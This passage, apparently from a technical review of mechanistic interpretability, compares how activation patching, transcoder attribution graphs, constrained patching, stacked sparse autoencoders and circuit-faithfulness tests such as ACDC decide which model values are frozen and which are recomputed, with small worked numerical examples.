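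For an activation at such an early position, the total effect minus the direct effect is the effect through later components. In late layers, where an MLP has both kinds of effect, the difference can include an interaction as well as compensation by later layers.

After the first layer, patching only the persona word's position quickly loses its effect, but patching layers 2 and 3 at all positions still has a large effect. Perhaps the persona's influence has spread to other tokens by then.

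Poonia and Jain argue that early MLPs process meaning, because the prompts differ in one word while their syntax stays the same. Their experiment doesn't quite show this, because any layer that passes on which word stands at a position would have a large total effect there, whether or not it represents what the word means. Zhang and Nanda note that the first MLP of GPT-2 strongly influences the output whatever the task. Swapping "good" and "sharp" had noticeably less effect than most other swaps, which fits the claim about meaning but doesn't single out the early MLPs, since two runs that differ less will produce a smaller effect at almost any component.

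Better evidence supports a route from the early MLPs to attention. Several middle heads of Llama 1B attend strongly to racial descriptions. Patching MLP activations from the "good student" run into the "Asian student" run made those heads attend much less to the persona word, and patching only that word's position was enough to produce the effect. For most heads, patching MLPs beyond the first layer made little difference.

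Qwen 2.5 1.5B differs from the Llama models here too: its first attention layer and its 18th MLP have high total effects. Poonia and Jain do not explain why. The attention result resembles what Choe and colleagues found for factual recall in a model of the same family and size, though the two studies used different tasks and patches.

### Freezing one class of mediators or all of them

The experiments on facts and on personas both hold later components at their base-run values, but a researcher can learn different things from them.

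| | Frozen MLPs in factual recall | Splice before the final normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Patched value | Residual stream at one subject token | Output of one MLP layer |
| Held at base-run values | Later MLPs at that token | Every later head and MLP |
| Free to respond | Attention everywhere, MLPs at other tokens | Only the final normalisation |
| Effect at early positions | Can be large | Always zero |

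An effect that survives freezing the MLPs at one token may still pass through dozens of attention heads, so it is direct only in the sense that it bypasses those MLPs. An effect that survives the splice is not mediated by any later head or MLP. When the effect disappears, freezing only the MLPs gives the more specific result, because it points to the MLPs at that token, while the splice points only to something later in the network.

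A partial freeze could also test the route that Poonia and Jain propose. A researcher would patch the first MLP at the persona word and recompute, then repeat the patch with attention layers 9 to 11 held at their base-run outputs. If most of the effect disappeared, it would be passing through those layers. If most of it remained, either the fall in attention to the persona word would be a side effect, or other layers could replace their contribution.

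## Feature interventions in circuit tracing

The experiments on factual recall treat a whole MLP as one unit, but a single MLP takes part in many unrelated computations, and so do most of its neurons. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses smaller units called features, each of which ideally responds to something a person can name, such as the word "digital". The method produces a graph of how features affect one another on a single prompt, and the researchers then test parts of the graph by changing features in the model. Both the graph and the tests freeze some later values and let others respond, but they freeze different sets of values.

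### From MLPs to features

The features come from a transcoder, a second network trained to predict an MLP's output from its input. It has far more features than the MLP has neurons, but training penalises activating many at once, so only a few are active on any token. Each active feature adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the predicted output. A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at a layer, but not what an MLP computes from them.

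Ameisen and colleagues use a *cross-layer* transcoder. A feature in layer k takes its input from the residual stream at that layer, but it has a separate output vector for the MLP of its own layer and for that of every later layer. The predicted output of the MLP in layer ℓ is

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} W_{k→ℓ} a_k,

where a_k lists the activations of the features in layer k and the matrix W_{k→ℓ} contains their output vectors for layer ℓ.

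One cross-layer feature can therefore replace a signal that many successive MLPs amplify. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a transcoder with separate features for each layer produced a path of seven consecutive Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version reduced them to features in layer 1. This makes the graph easier to read but can hide part of the computation. The per-layer graph contained Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced each other from layer to layer, and if the original model does the same, the cross-layer graph omits that interaction.

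The researchers trained transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, of which 88 are active on an average token, and its normalised reconstruction error is about 11.5 per cent. The largest for Haiku has 30 million features, of which 235 are active on an average token, and its error is 21.7 per cent.

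### The replacement model and its local version

Ameisen and colleagues build a "replacement model" by substituting the transcoder's prediction for the output of every MLP, then running the whole network, including attention. Every layer is recomputed, so an error in an early layer changes the input of every later feature, and the transcoder was not trained on such altered inputs. With the largest transcoder, the replacement model and the original 18-layer model agree on the most likely next token for 50 per cent of the test prompts. This isn't the rate for ordinary text, because the researchers kept only prompts on which the original model predicts the right token with less than 80 per cent confidence.

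A network that disagrees with the original half the time is a poor guide to why the original gave a particular answer. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore build a *local* replacement model. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, adapt the method to image generators and list its substitutions:

1. Each normalisation keeps the denominator it had in the base run.
2. Each attention layer keeps its attention patterns from the base run.
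3. A transcoder plus a stored error replaces each MLP. The error is the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction in the base run.

With these substitutions, every activation and logit on the base prompt matches the original. The match is guaranteed, so it isn't evidence that the two networks work in the same way. Suppose an MLP outputs 5 in the base run and its transcoder predicts 4.4. The stored error is 0.6, so the local model also outputs 5. If a patch then changes the input so that the real MLP would output 7 and the transcoder predicts 5.9, the local model gives 6.5, because the stored error, like any other frozen value, can't respond to the patch.

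When the researchers gave Haiku a malware request written in scrambled letters, almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were stored errors, so the graph could not show what had activated the refusal features.

### Edges as direct effects

An attribution graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features, the stored errors and the likeliest output tokens. The edge from a source feature s to a target t has the weight

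A = a_s × w,

where a_s is the activation of the source and w is the change in the target's input per unit of the source. The researchers compute w with a backward pass that stops gradients at the frozen parts.

Everything between two features is now linear, because the residual stream adds vectors and a head with a frozen pattern takes a fixed weighted sum of them. Apart from constant terms, a feature's input is therefore the sum of its incoming edges. With edges of 2.0, 1.5 and −0.8, the input is 2.7. The feature's activation equals its input above a threshold and is zero below it. If the threshold is 1.4, removing the source of the 1.5 edge lowers the input to 1.2 and switches the feature off, so its activation falls by 2.7 rather than 1.5.

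Each edge is a direct effect that excludes mediation through the MLPs and attention patterns but includes mediation through the heads' outputs. An edge can therefore run from an early word in the prompt to the last position, even though a full splice would measure zero effect between them.

For longer paths, the researchers calculate an influence score. They take the absolute value of every edge, scale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1, multiply the edges along each path and add up the products. Because of the absolute values, opposing paths can't cancel. A feature that raises a logit by 2 along one path and lowers it by 2 along another has a total effect of zero but may have a high influence score.

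### Constrained patching

The graph describes the local replacement model, so a claim about the original model needs an experiment on the original model. Ameisen and colleagues call their main procedure *constrained patching*. To change a feature that begins in layer 3, over the range from layer 3 to layer 8, a researcher would take these steps:

1. Run the prompt and store every MLP output, attention pattern and feature activation.
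2. Choose a factor M for the feature's activation. A factor of 0 removes the feature, and −1 reverses it.
3. For each layer in the range, add (M − 1) × activation × the feature's output vector for that layer to the stored MLP output.
4. Hold the MLPs in the range at these new values, so that none of them responds to the changes below it.
5. Run the model onward from layer 8. Compute the later MLPs afresh, but keep every attention pattern at its base-run value.

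Adding the changed output vectors layer by layer during an ordinary forward pass risks counting the feature twice. Suppose a feature writes 1 to each of the MLP outputs of layers 2 and 3, and the real MLP in layer 3 produces its 1 only because the 1 from layer 2 is in the stream. Removing the feature should take 2 out of the stream. If the researcher subtracts 1 at layer 2 and then runs layer 3, the MLP there no longer produces its 1, so subtracting another 1 there takes out 3 in all. Constrained patching subtracts 1 from the stored output of each layer, which takes out 2.

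Constrained patching splices within the range of layers and recomputes the layers after it with frozen attention patterns. Moving the end of the range later includes more of what the feature writes but stops more MLPs from responding. If the range reaches the last layer, no MLP can respond, and the experiment measures only a direct effect.

### How far the range should reach

The 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, features for the word "Analytics" act mainly through three groups of features in layers 13 and beyond, which the researchers label "say _A", "say DA_" and "say DAG".

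Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the "Analytics" features over layer ranges that all started at layer 1 but ended at different layers. Based on the graph, they expected the effect on "DAG" to level off before the range reached layer 13, then shrink as the range extended toward the last layer. A range that includes the "say" features holds their output at its stored value, so suppressing "Analytics" can't affect "DAG" through them.

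A small example shows how the effect can grow and then shrink. A feature writes 1 to the stream in layer 1 and another 1 in layer 2. The MLPs in layers 3 and 4 each take in this signal of 2 and add 2 to a logit. Removing the feature then has these effects:

| Last layer of the range | Layers still free to respond | Change in the logit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 4 | −2 |
| 2 | 3, 4 | −4 |
| 3 | 4 | −2 |
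| 4 | none | 0 |

The total effect is −4, and only the range that ends at layer 2 gives that value. A researcher who tried only the longest range would conclude that the feature doesn't matter.

In the acronym study, the researchers chose for each group of features the range that suppressed the logit most. That choice works in the small example, but it can overstate the total effect in a model that compensates. Suppose layer 4 adds 2 to the logit as before, while layer 3 receives the same signal and subtracts 1. Removing the feature removes both contributions, so the total effect is −1. A range that ends at layer 3 keeps that layer's output fixed, so the measured effect is −2, and the search would choose that range.

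The strength of the intervention also affects the size of the result. Setting a feature to zero often changed the output too little, so the researchers usually reversed features or set them to larger negative multiples of their original values. Reversing "say _A", a group of only one feature, had a minor effect on "DAG", and a clear effect required a factor of −5. The researchers suspect that their experiments capture only part of each mechanism. A factor of −5 can also produce activations far from any that occur in normal use, which raises the concern that Grant and colleagues describe. These results are better evidence of which features lie downstream of others than of how much a feature contributed in the base run.

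### Which claims the experiment can test

Constrained patching confirms direct edges almost automatically. With frozen attention patterns, an edge is a fixed linear effect of one feature's output on another's input. If the patching range ends at the layer where the target takes its input, the experiment repeats the calculation behind the edge, as Ameisen and colleagues state. Suppose feature A excites B, B excites C, and C raises the logit of a token. Suppressing A must weaken B, so the experiment tests only the effects on C and the token's logit.

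On "calc: 36+59=", Haiku's graph has one set of paths for the last digit of the sum and others for its approximate size. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 also suppressed the later features for the sum's last digit, but left those for its size mostly intact. The answer changed from 95 to 98. The researchers warn against reading much into the 8 as the last digit of 9 + 9, because suppressing the features for the 9 gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest.

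Constrained patching misses some of a change's knock-on effects inside the range. If a range covers layers 1 to 5 and the change affects a feature in layer 3, constrained patching overwrites at least part of what that feature would have done in layers 4 and 5. The appendix of the paper therefore describes *iterative patching*, which recomputes the features within the range, so features that were inactive in the base run can become active. The researcher changes a feature, computes the new residual stream at the next layer, applies the transcoder to it, and repeats this up to the end of the range. The researcher then puts the resulting stream back into the model.

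Iterative patching measures something closer to a total effect, but the transcoder, rather than the model's own MLPs, computes the responses within the range. Its errors accumulate each time it encodes and decodes the stream. If the two kinds of patching disagree, the extra effect in the iterative version may come from a real response or from those errors. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for checking a graph because it excludes most indirect effects.

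### A planned word and its article

Each feature in a per-layer transcoder writes to the output of only one MLP, so a researcher can change the feature there and recompute everything afterwards without double counting. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) use such transcoders in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and compare recomputing with freezing on the same features. They build the graphs and run the interventions with the open-source library presented in *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025).

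The task is to continue sentences like "Someone who handles financial records is" with the right article, "a" or "an". The choice depends on a word the model has not yet produced, here "accountant". The 14-billion-parameter model predicts "an" in more than 80 per cent of cases that need it, while the two smallest models always predict "a". In the graphs, features for "accountant" are already active at "is" and feed into features that promote "an".

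Hanna and Ameisen first changed a model's planning features while letting its other features respond. When the model had answered correctly, setting the planning features to zero lowered the probability of "an". When it had answered wrongly, multiplying them by five raised that probability sharply. Neither change made much difference when the right article was "a", which is far more common. Changing randomly chosen features did not improve the answers.

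These results don't show that the model works back from the noun to the article, because the output vector of an "accountant" feature might point towards "an" in the unembedding matrix and so raise that logit directly. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the interventions with all other features frozen. The effects became much weaker, and multiplying the planning features by five now hurt as often as it helped. Freezing also weakened the effects in a similar task with "is" and "are", though less.

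The comparison is good evidence that most of the effect passes through other features, but it doesn't show which ones, because the freeze covers all of them at once. Hanna and Ameisen believe they are the features that promote "a" or "an", which fits the graphs. Freezing only those features would test this directly.

### How well the graphs predict interventions

Ameisen and colleagues also checked their graphs more generally, on 20 prompts. They used constrained patching to remove each feature, one at a time, and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. The feature's influence score predicted these changes best, followed by its direct edge to the output and then its activation.

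For pairs of features, they removed the first feature and compared the change in the second's activation with the first's influence on the second in the graph. The Spearman correlation was 0.72. Each patch covered the removed feature's own layer and the next two, so some of this agreement is built in, for the same reason that direct edges are nearly certain to pass. The measurement ignores the direction of each change, so it doesn't show how often the graph predicts the right sign.

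In a stricter test, the researchers made the same small change in the local replacement model and in the original model, with attention patterns frozen in both, and compared the resulting changes to the whole residual stream in later layers. One layer after the intervention, the two changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4.

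The two numbers are consistent. If a predicted vector has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the true vector, the squared distance between them is at least 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 of the true vector's squared length, whatever the predicted vector's length. An error of 0.4 is barely above that minimum, so one layer after the change, the local model's prediction seems to be about the right size but somewhat wrong in direction.

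The discrepancies grow in later layers. The direction of the change drifts gradually, but its size can become very inaccurate, especially with larger transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues suspect the frozen normalisation denominators, which can't grow with the residual stream and therefore can't dampen the change. Attention can't be the cause, because both models had frozen attention patterns. They conclude that the graphs predict effects reasonably well over a few layers and much less well over many.

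Other researchers have tested such graphs under different conditions. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, change features in a version of Gemma-3-4B in which transcoders replace the MLPs. A successful test therefore supports a claim about the modified network, and the original may respond differently. Mazur and colleagues use a transcoder only for the MLP that contains the changed feature, let the rest of the image generator run normally, and judge the finished image. Their test therefore includes responses that the graph leaves out, including those of 38 later blocks that it doesn't cover at all. When raters didn't know which images had been altered, changing features chosen from the graph still corrected the generator's preference for an object's usual colour more often than changing the target feature alone.

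### What frozen attention hides

A graph with frozen attention patterns shows what a head carries from one position to another, but not why the head attends there, which is the main question for some behaviours. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". An induction head can predict "Sally" by attending to the word that followed the first "Aunt". The graph has edges from the earlier "Sally" to the output "Sally", but it doesn't show why the model attended to that word.

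A multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War gave a similar result. The graph traces the answer "B" to features that are active just after "(B)" in the question, but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Further interventions showed that three features that seem to mark a correct answer play a crucial part.

Constrained patching can't reveal such an omission, because it freezes the same attention patterns. In the indirect-object task, for example, the S-Inhibition heads change where the Name Movers attend. A graph of that task would show the Name Movers copying "Mary" but not this influence, and a constrained patch wouldn't show it either. Poonia and Jain found that early MLPs affect how strongly middle heads attend to a persona word, and both methods would leave out that effect too.

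Hanna and Ameisen found a likely case of this in rhyming couplets. At the end of the first line, Qwen-3 models have some features that mark the end of a line of verse and others that represent the rhyme. The researchers set the end-of-line features to −5 times their normal values and let the models write the second line. They used only couplets that the models had previously rhymed. In all but the smallest model, fewer than 20 per cent still rhymed, although the text remained fluent.

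The researchers think that the end-of-line features act through the keys of attention heads, which help later positions find the rhyme. This effect can appear only if attention patterns are free to change. Disrupting the attention patterns of the heads involved also reduced rhyming, though by less, which supports this explanation without ruling out others. A factor of −5 is a strong intervention and may also have damaged the rhyme information stored at that position.

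Including attention patterns in the graph is possible but takes a lot of computation. An attention score depends on both a query and a key, so each contribution to it comes from a pair of features. With about a hundred active features at each position, a single head has about 10,000 feature pairs for every two positions it compares. Ameisen and colleagues also suspect that one behaviour may be spread over several heads, so analysing each head separately could mislead. They suggest training sparse replacements for attention layers, similar to the transcoders that replace MLPs. Tools that include attention have since appeared. Neuronpedia (2026), a site that hosts interpretability tools, announced one from the group OpenMOSS that generates graphs using methods called LORSA and QK tracing (QK stands for queries and keys).

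### Autoencoders at several layers

The replacement model's problem also arises when researchers insert sparse autoencoders into several layers at once. Each autoencoder replaces the residual stream with its reconstruction, so later autoencoders receive a stream that earlier ones have already altered. In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) measured the resulting degradation in Gemma-2-9B, a 42-layer model, with autoencoders at four, five or seven layers.

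They compared two ways of inserting the autoencoders. In *teacher-forced* replacement, each autoencoder receives the activation from an unmodified run, so no insertion affects the input of another. In *sequential-online* replacement, the model runs once with all the autoencoders in place, and each receives the activation computed in that run. Only the online version involves recomputing in the usual sense.

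Ordinary autoencoders run online raised the model's cross-entropy, its average loss in predicting the next token, by 1.591 to 2.371, depending on the layers chosen. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave the correct tokens fell by a factor of about 5 to 11.

Poduval and colleagues respond by training each later autoencoder only on what is new at its layer. Their method, ReSAE, first fits a linear map with a constant term that predicts the activation h₂ at one chosen layer from the activation h₁ at the previous one. The later autoencoder then learns to reconstruct the remainder,

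r = h₂ − (A h₁ + c).

When the autoencoders run together, the method predicts h₂ from the *reconstructed* earlier activation, subtracts that prediction from the incoming stream, encodes the remainder, and adds the prediction back.

Suppose the activations are single numbers rather than vectors, with A = 0.9 and c = 0. In the base run, h₁ is 10 and h₂ is 11, so the remainder is 11 − 0.9 × 10 = 2. If the first autoencoder reconstructs h₁ as 9, and the layers in between pass the change on as the map predicts, the stream at the second layer becomes 10.1. An ordinary autoencoder then receives 10.1 instead of 11. ReSAE subtracts 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 and still receives 2, as in the base run. But it then writes back 8.1 + 2 = 10.1, so the method keeps the later encoder's input familiar without correcting the earlier error.

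In Gemma, this roughly halved the online increase in loss, to between 0.743 and 1.093. With teacher forcing, the new autoencoders raised the loss by 0.026 to 0.058, so the smallest online increase is about 13 times the largest teacher-forced one.

However, the teacher-forced loss doesn't measure the combined effect of several insertions. If each autoencoder replaces the whole stream at every position, nothing inserted earlier can affect the output, because the last insertion is computed from clean activations and overwrites the stream. For ordinary autoencoders, the teacher-forced loss is therefore that of the last insertion alone. For ReSAE, the last reconstruction also uses the features of every earlier autoencoder, through the chain of linear maps. With four layers and 160 active features per layer, it can use 640 features, while an ordinary autoencoder has 160. Some of ReSAE's advantage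 in both modes may come from this larger number.

In Pythia-1.4B, the result depends on how many features may be active. With 40 allowed per layer, ordinary autoencoders did less damage online than ReSAE, but with 160, ReSAE did less. Poduval and colleagues also compared the damage from inserting all four autoencoders together with the sum of the damage from inserting each alone. For ordinary autoencoders, the joint damage was well below the sum, plausibly because a later insertion can't destroy information that an earlier one has already removed. With 80 or more active features, ReSAE's joint damage was much closer to the sum. That makes it easier to predict from single insertions, but not necessarily lower, since at 80 features ReSAE still did no better online than ordinary autoencoders.

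Ordinary autoencoders also scored higher than ReSAE at every setting when the researchers removed features in all four layers together to make a classifier ignore a misleading cue. The gap was largest at 160 active features, where ordinary autoencoders scored −0.013 and ReSAE scored −0.124. Poduval and colleagues suggest that removing ReSAE's features in several layers at once can also remove information that the task needs.

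## Testing a whole circuit with stored and recomputed values

Testing a circuit also means changing a model in many places at once. A circuit is a subgraph of the model, a set of components (nodes) and connections between them (edges) that supposedly carries out a task without the rest. To test one, a researcher usually runs the model on a base prompt where it does the task, and replaces the values outside the circuit with stored values from a source run where the task is absent. The model recomputes the values inside the circuit. If the output stays close to the original, researchers call the circuit faithful.

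"Outside the circuit" can refer to nodes, edges or whole paths, and the choice determines which values stay stored.

### Replacing a node, an edge or a path

Suppose A feeds C both directly and through B. B computes −A/2, and the output C is A + B. In the base run, A is 4, B is −2 and C is 2. In the source run, all three are 0.

| Replaced | Stored values in use | Recomputed | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
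| Node A | A's source value, sent to both B and C | B and C | 0 | −2 |
| Edge from A to C | A's source value, sent to C; B's base value | C | −2 | −4 |
| Path from A through B to C | A's source value, sent to B; A's base value, sent to C | B and C | 4 | +2 |

The first output shows A's total effect, when everything after A can change in response. The second shows A's direct effect on C, and the third shows its indirect effect through B. The direct and indirect effects add up to the total here because the output is a plain sum.

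In a real model, more components would follow C, and an edge patch recomputes those too, as in the path patching of the Name Movers' queries.

Suppose a researcher claims that the circuit has all three nodes but only two edges, A to C and B to C. A node test has no nodes outside the circuit to replace, so the output stays at 2 and the circuit scores 100 per cent, whichever edges the researcher listed. An edge test puts A's source value on the missing edge from A to B, so B becomes 0 and the output rises to 4, or 200 per cent of the original. The score is this high because the circuit lacks a connection that holds the output down, not because the circuit is better than the model.

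A researcher can also work in the opposite direction, running the source prompt and inserting base values at the circuit's nodes. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out that this lets the base prompt's signal leak through edges that are not in the circuit, because components outside the circuit recompute their outputs from the inserted values. The experiment also can't show whether the circuit's nodes could have computed their values from one another, because those values are stored. A circuit made up of only the Name Movers might do well on this test, although it contains nothing that determines where they attend.

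### Different inputs on different routes

An edge patch already gives A two values at once, one for B and one for C. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extend this to any set of paths. Take a network with two layers, f and g, that both add to a residual stream:

y = x + f(x) + g(x + f(x)).

The input x occurs four times, once for each path from input to output. If each occurrence gets its own label, the formula becomes

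y = x₁ + f(x₂) + g(x₃ + f(x₄)).

When all four places hold the same prompt, the program is equivalent to the original network. To test the claim that g doesn't use f's output, a researcher puts the source prompt in x₄ and the base prompt in the other three places. The program then computes f twice, once on the base prompt for the final output and once on the source prompt for g.

For example, let f double its input and g square it, with x equal to 1 in the base run and 0 in the source run. The original output is 1 + 2 + 9 = 12. Changing x₄ alone gives 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, a fall of 8, so the claim is false. Changing x₃ alone gives 1 + 2 + 4 = 7, a fall of 5. Changing both gives 3, a fall of 9 rather than 13, the sum of the separate falls. Paths that meet in a nonlinear component interact just as components do, so a researcher has to test a set of paths together.

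A hypothesis in this framework is a list of the important paths. All other paths carry values from the source prompt. The researchers average the absolute difference between the patched and original results across examples, then divide by the same average for an empty hypothesis, which lists no paths as important. The proportion explained is one minus this ratio. It is negative when a hypothesis does worse than the empty one.

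In their study of two induction heads, the researchers first restricted the paths into the heads' values, queries and keys separately. These hypotheses explained about 64, 49 and 53 per cent of the heads' effect on the loss, respectively. With all three restrictions applied together, the figure was only 28.2 per cent, which shows that each part of an explanation can look acceptable when the whole explains little.

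Even a perfect score shows only that the listed paths are sufficient. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues imagine a behaviour decided by a majority vote of identical components. Any set that contains a majority reproduces the behaviour exactly, although the remaining components also contribute. A circuit that leaves out backup heads could pass the test for the same reason.

The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so Miller and colleagues think that testing complete paths is often intractable. Many automated circuit searches work with edges instead.

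### Removing edges one at a time

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automate the search for a circuit with an algorithm called ACDC. It works as follows:

1. Run the source prompts and store every activation.
2. Start with the complete graph as the candidate circuit, and begin at the output node.
3. Take one edge into the current node and give it its source value. Keep all the edges removed so far at their source values, and recompute the rest.
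4. Measure how much further the output has moved from the full model's, using the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions.
5. If the increase is below a chosen threshold, remove the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.
6. Repeat this for every edge into the node, then move on to earlier nodes.

ACDC first tests the edges into the output, so these tests measure direct effects. An S-Inhibition head would probably lose its edge to the output at this stage, but it can stay in the circuit because ACDC later tests its edges into the Name Movers.

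Early in the search, almost every later component is free to respond to a test, but late in the search most edges carry stored values. On the task of completing a year so that it is later than a given one, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's 32,000 edges, so 99.8 per cent of the edges carried source values by the end. Earlier manual work had found all 68, which included all five types of component in the manual circuit.

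Whether ACDC keeps an edge depends on which edges it has already removed. Suppose two edges carry the same information and either one is enough. ACDC will remove whichever it tests first and keep the other, which is now needed. Conmy and colleagues treat the testing order as a setting of the algorithm and report one case in which it affected their results. They also warn that ACDC is not robust and fails at some settings.

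In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran ACDC 75 times on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to continue a repeated sequence of tokens, which were grouped by how common they were in the training data. The circuits for rare and common tokens had different edges, but edges found for only one group also helped with the others, so the differences need not mean separate mechanisms. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most groups recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Repeated runs on the same group also gave different circuits. The researchers conclude that ACDC picks one of many interchangeable subgraphs, partly because a model has redundant routes.

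### One published circuit, several scores

Wang and colleagues reported that their indirect-object circuit retained 87 per cent of GPT-2 small's logit difference when they replaced each head's output with its average over three-name sentences at every token position where the circuit doesn't use that head. But they describe the circuit as a set of edges, and this test ablates only nodes, so many edges outside the circuit stay intact. For example, the Previous Token heads could still send their outputs directly to the Name Movers, a connection the circuit doesn't include.

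When Miller and colleagues replaced the edges outside the circuit instead, the median score was well over 100 per cent. In a summary on the forum LessWrong, *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, they put the average close to 150 per cent. This is worrying because they consider replacing edges the best representation of the original hypothesis. The score probably exceeds 100 per cent because the listed edges leave out some of the model's suppression, as in the small graph above, but the researchers don't test this.

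The gap between 87 and 150 per cent comes partly from the change from nodes to edges and partly from the number of sentences averaged over. The score rises with that number. According to the summary, about four sentences are enough to reproduce the 87 per cent, while Miller and colleagues used 100 for their own comparison. They suspect that averages over a few sentences are still biased towards particular wrong names.

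They also varied the other choices:

- Single source values gave lower scores than averages. The difference was statistically clear for nodes (p = 0.00001) but not for edges.
- Replacing values at every token position, rather than only where the circuit doesn't use them, also lowered the score.
- Wang and colleagues divided the average logit difference of the circuit by that of the model. Computing the ratio for each prompt and then averaging gave a much higher score.

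On single prompts, some scores exceed 10,000 per cent. This can happen when the model gives the two answers nearly equal logits. For example, if the model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 1, the circuit scores 10,000 per cent. The scores vary widely even without such cases, so the average can be good even when the circuit behaves unlike the model on many prompts.

Bayat Makou and colleagues find a large gap between nodes and edges in the Pythia circuits as well. Keeping every outgoing edge of the circuit's nodes gave up to 85 percentage points more accuracy than keeping only the edges that ACDC had selected. In GPT-2 small, too, the edges by themselves reproduce the model less well than the node test suggests, even though the edge test gave the higher number. That number was a logit difference, which can exceed the model's own, whereas accuracy can't exceed 100 per cent.

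### Separating what is recomputed from what is inserted

A researcher has to change only the nodes or edges that receive replacement values to isolate the effect of recomputing, and only the values themselves to isolate their effect. Miller and colleagues do both, and one of their cases shows that the two effects can depend on each other.

That case is a circuit in a four-layer attention-only model, which fills in argument names in the description of a Python function. With single source values at the nodes outside it, the circuit put the right name first on 58 per cent of prompts, compared with 56 per cent for the full model. Testing edges instead of nodes made the circuit look considerably worse with single source values, but better with averages. So an edge test doesn't raise or lower a score by a fixed amount.

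In other cases, only the replacement value differs. Pythia-2.8B can say whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When Miller and colleagues replaced all the activations with averages, the model was right about 33 per cent of the time, which is chance. When they used values from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, it was right 0 per cent of the time, because the inserted values favoured a specific wrong answer. A published circuit for the task also scored 0 per cent with these values. Miller and colleagues add that this doesn't refute the circuit's discoverers, who were looking for where recall happens, not for a complete circuit.

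Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give an even simpler example, using prompts of the form "The organization estimates that 50-". GPT-2 small continued them with a number 88.1 per cent of the time. Adding noise to the input of all its attention heads reduced this to 26.9 per cent. Using values from a prompt with a different number left it at 88.1 per cent, but greatly changed which numbers the model chose. Noise therefore disrupts both the heads that recognise a number and those that use its size, while substituting values from a prompt with another number disrupts only the use of size.

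This is why Miller and colleagues say that the choice of replacement value helps define the task. Replacing a component's output with zeros removes all the information in it, including what the prompts have in common, such as that a name should come next. An average over similar prompts keeps this shared information. If a researcher wants the circuit to include the mechanism for predicting that a name comes next, zeros are the better choice.

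The same issue affects tests of ACDC. Conmy and colleagues used it to try to recover the known circuits of small compiled transformers. In one transformer, an edge carries only the position of each token. Zeroing the edge breaks the model, but inserting a source value does nothing, since positions are the same in every prompt. The reference circuit included the edge, but ACDC tested edges with source values, which gave no reason to keep it. When Miller and colleagues also used source values to define the reference circuits, ACDC and two other algorithms, adapted to work on edges, recovered them perfectly.

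Li and Janson try to measure how much of an ablation's damage comes from the inserted value. They distinguish *deletion*, the loss of information about the prompt, from *spoofing*, in which the new value passes false information to later layers. Their optimal ablation replaces a component's output with the constant that does the least damage on average. Any constant deletes all the information about the prompt, so they attribute to spoofing any extra damage caused by inserting a zero, an average or a random source value.

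They applied this to each head and MLP of GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, recomputing all later layers. For the median component, replacing its value with the best constant did 33.0 per cent as much damage as replacing it with the average, 17.7 per cent as much as using a random source value and 11.1 per cent as much as using zero. The patched component and the recomputed layers were the same in each comparison, so these differences come only from the replacement value. By this measure, at least two thirds of the damage that the usual ablations do to a typical component comes from spoofing.

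For circuits of 1,000 edges, the best constants gave 62 per cent less loss than averages and 88 per cent less than random source values. This comparison isolates the effect of the replacement less well, because Li and Janson searched for a separate circuit for each kind of replacement, so the edges differ too. The constants are also trained for the task. They can give later layers information that the prompts share, though not information about which prompt is being processed, and a circuit that scores well with them may depend on that shared information.

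### Carrying a change along one path

An edge patch isolates one connection, but the change then spreads from the receiver. If we add a component D to the small graph that takes its input from B, computes −B/2 and sends the result to C, then in the base run D is 1 and C becomes 3. Replacing the edge from A to B with its source value sets B to 0, which also sets D to 0, and C becomes 4. This change of +1 combines the effects of two routes, one directly from B to C and the other through D.

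Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE* (short for "Isolating Path Effects"), separate such routes. Their method starts with the change Δ in the first component's output and passes it along a single path. At each component on the path, they compute

new Δ = f(x + Δ) − f(x),

where f is the component and x its stored input from the base run. They add the last Δ to the final residual stream and compute the logits. Only the components on the path run again, and each receives only the change from the one before it.

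On the path from A through B to C, A changes by −4. B outputs 0 instead of −2, a change of +2, and C rises from 3 to 5 while D keeps its stored value of 1. On the path that also includes D, the +2 change in B changes D by −1, and C falls from 3 to 2. The two path effects, +2 and −1, add up to the edge's +1 only because everything in this graph is linear.

There are too many paths to test them all, so the search starts at the logits and works backwards. It extends a partial path only if that path's effect exceeds a threshold. This relies on the assumption that a complete path has no more effect than its last part, which can fail when a component receives two signals that cancel. The component's output may then have little effect, so the search stops there, even though each signal would have had a large effect by itself.

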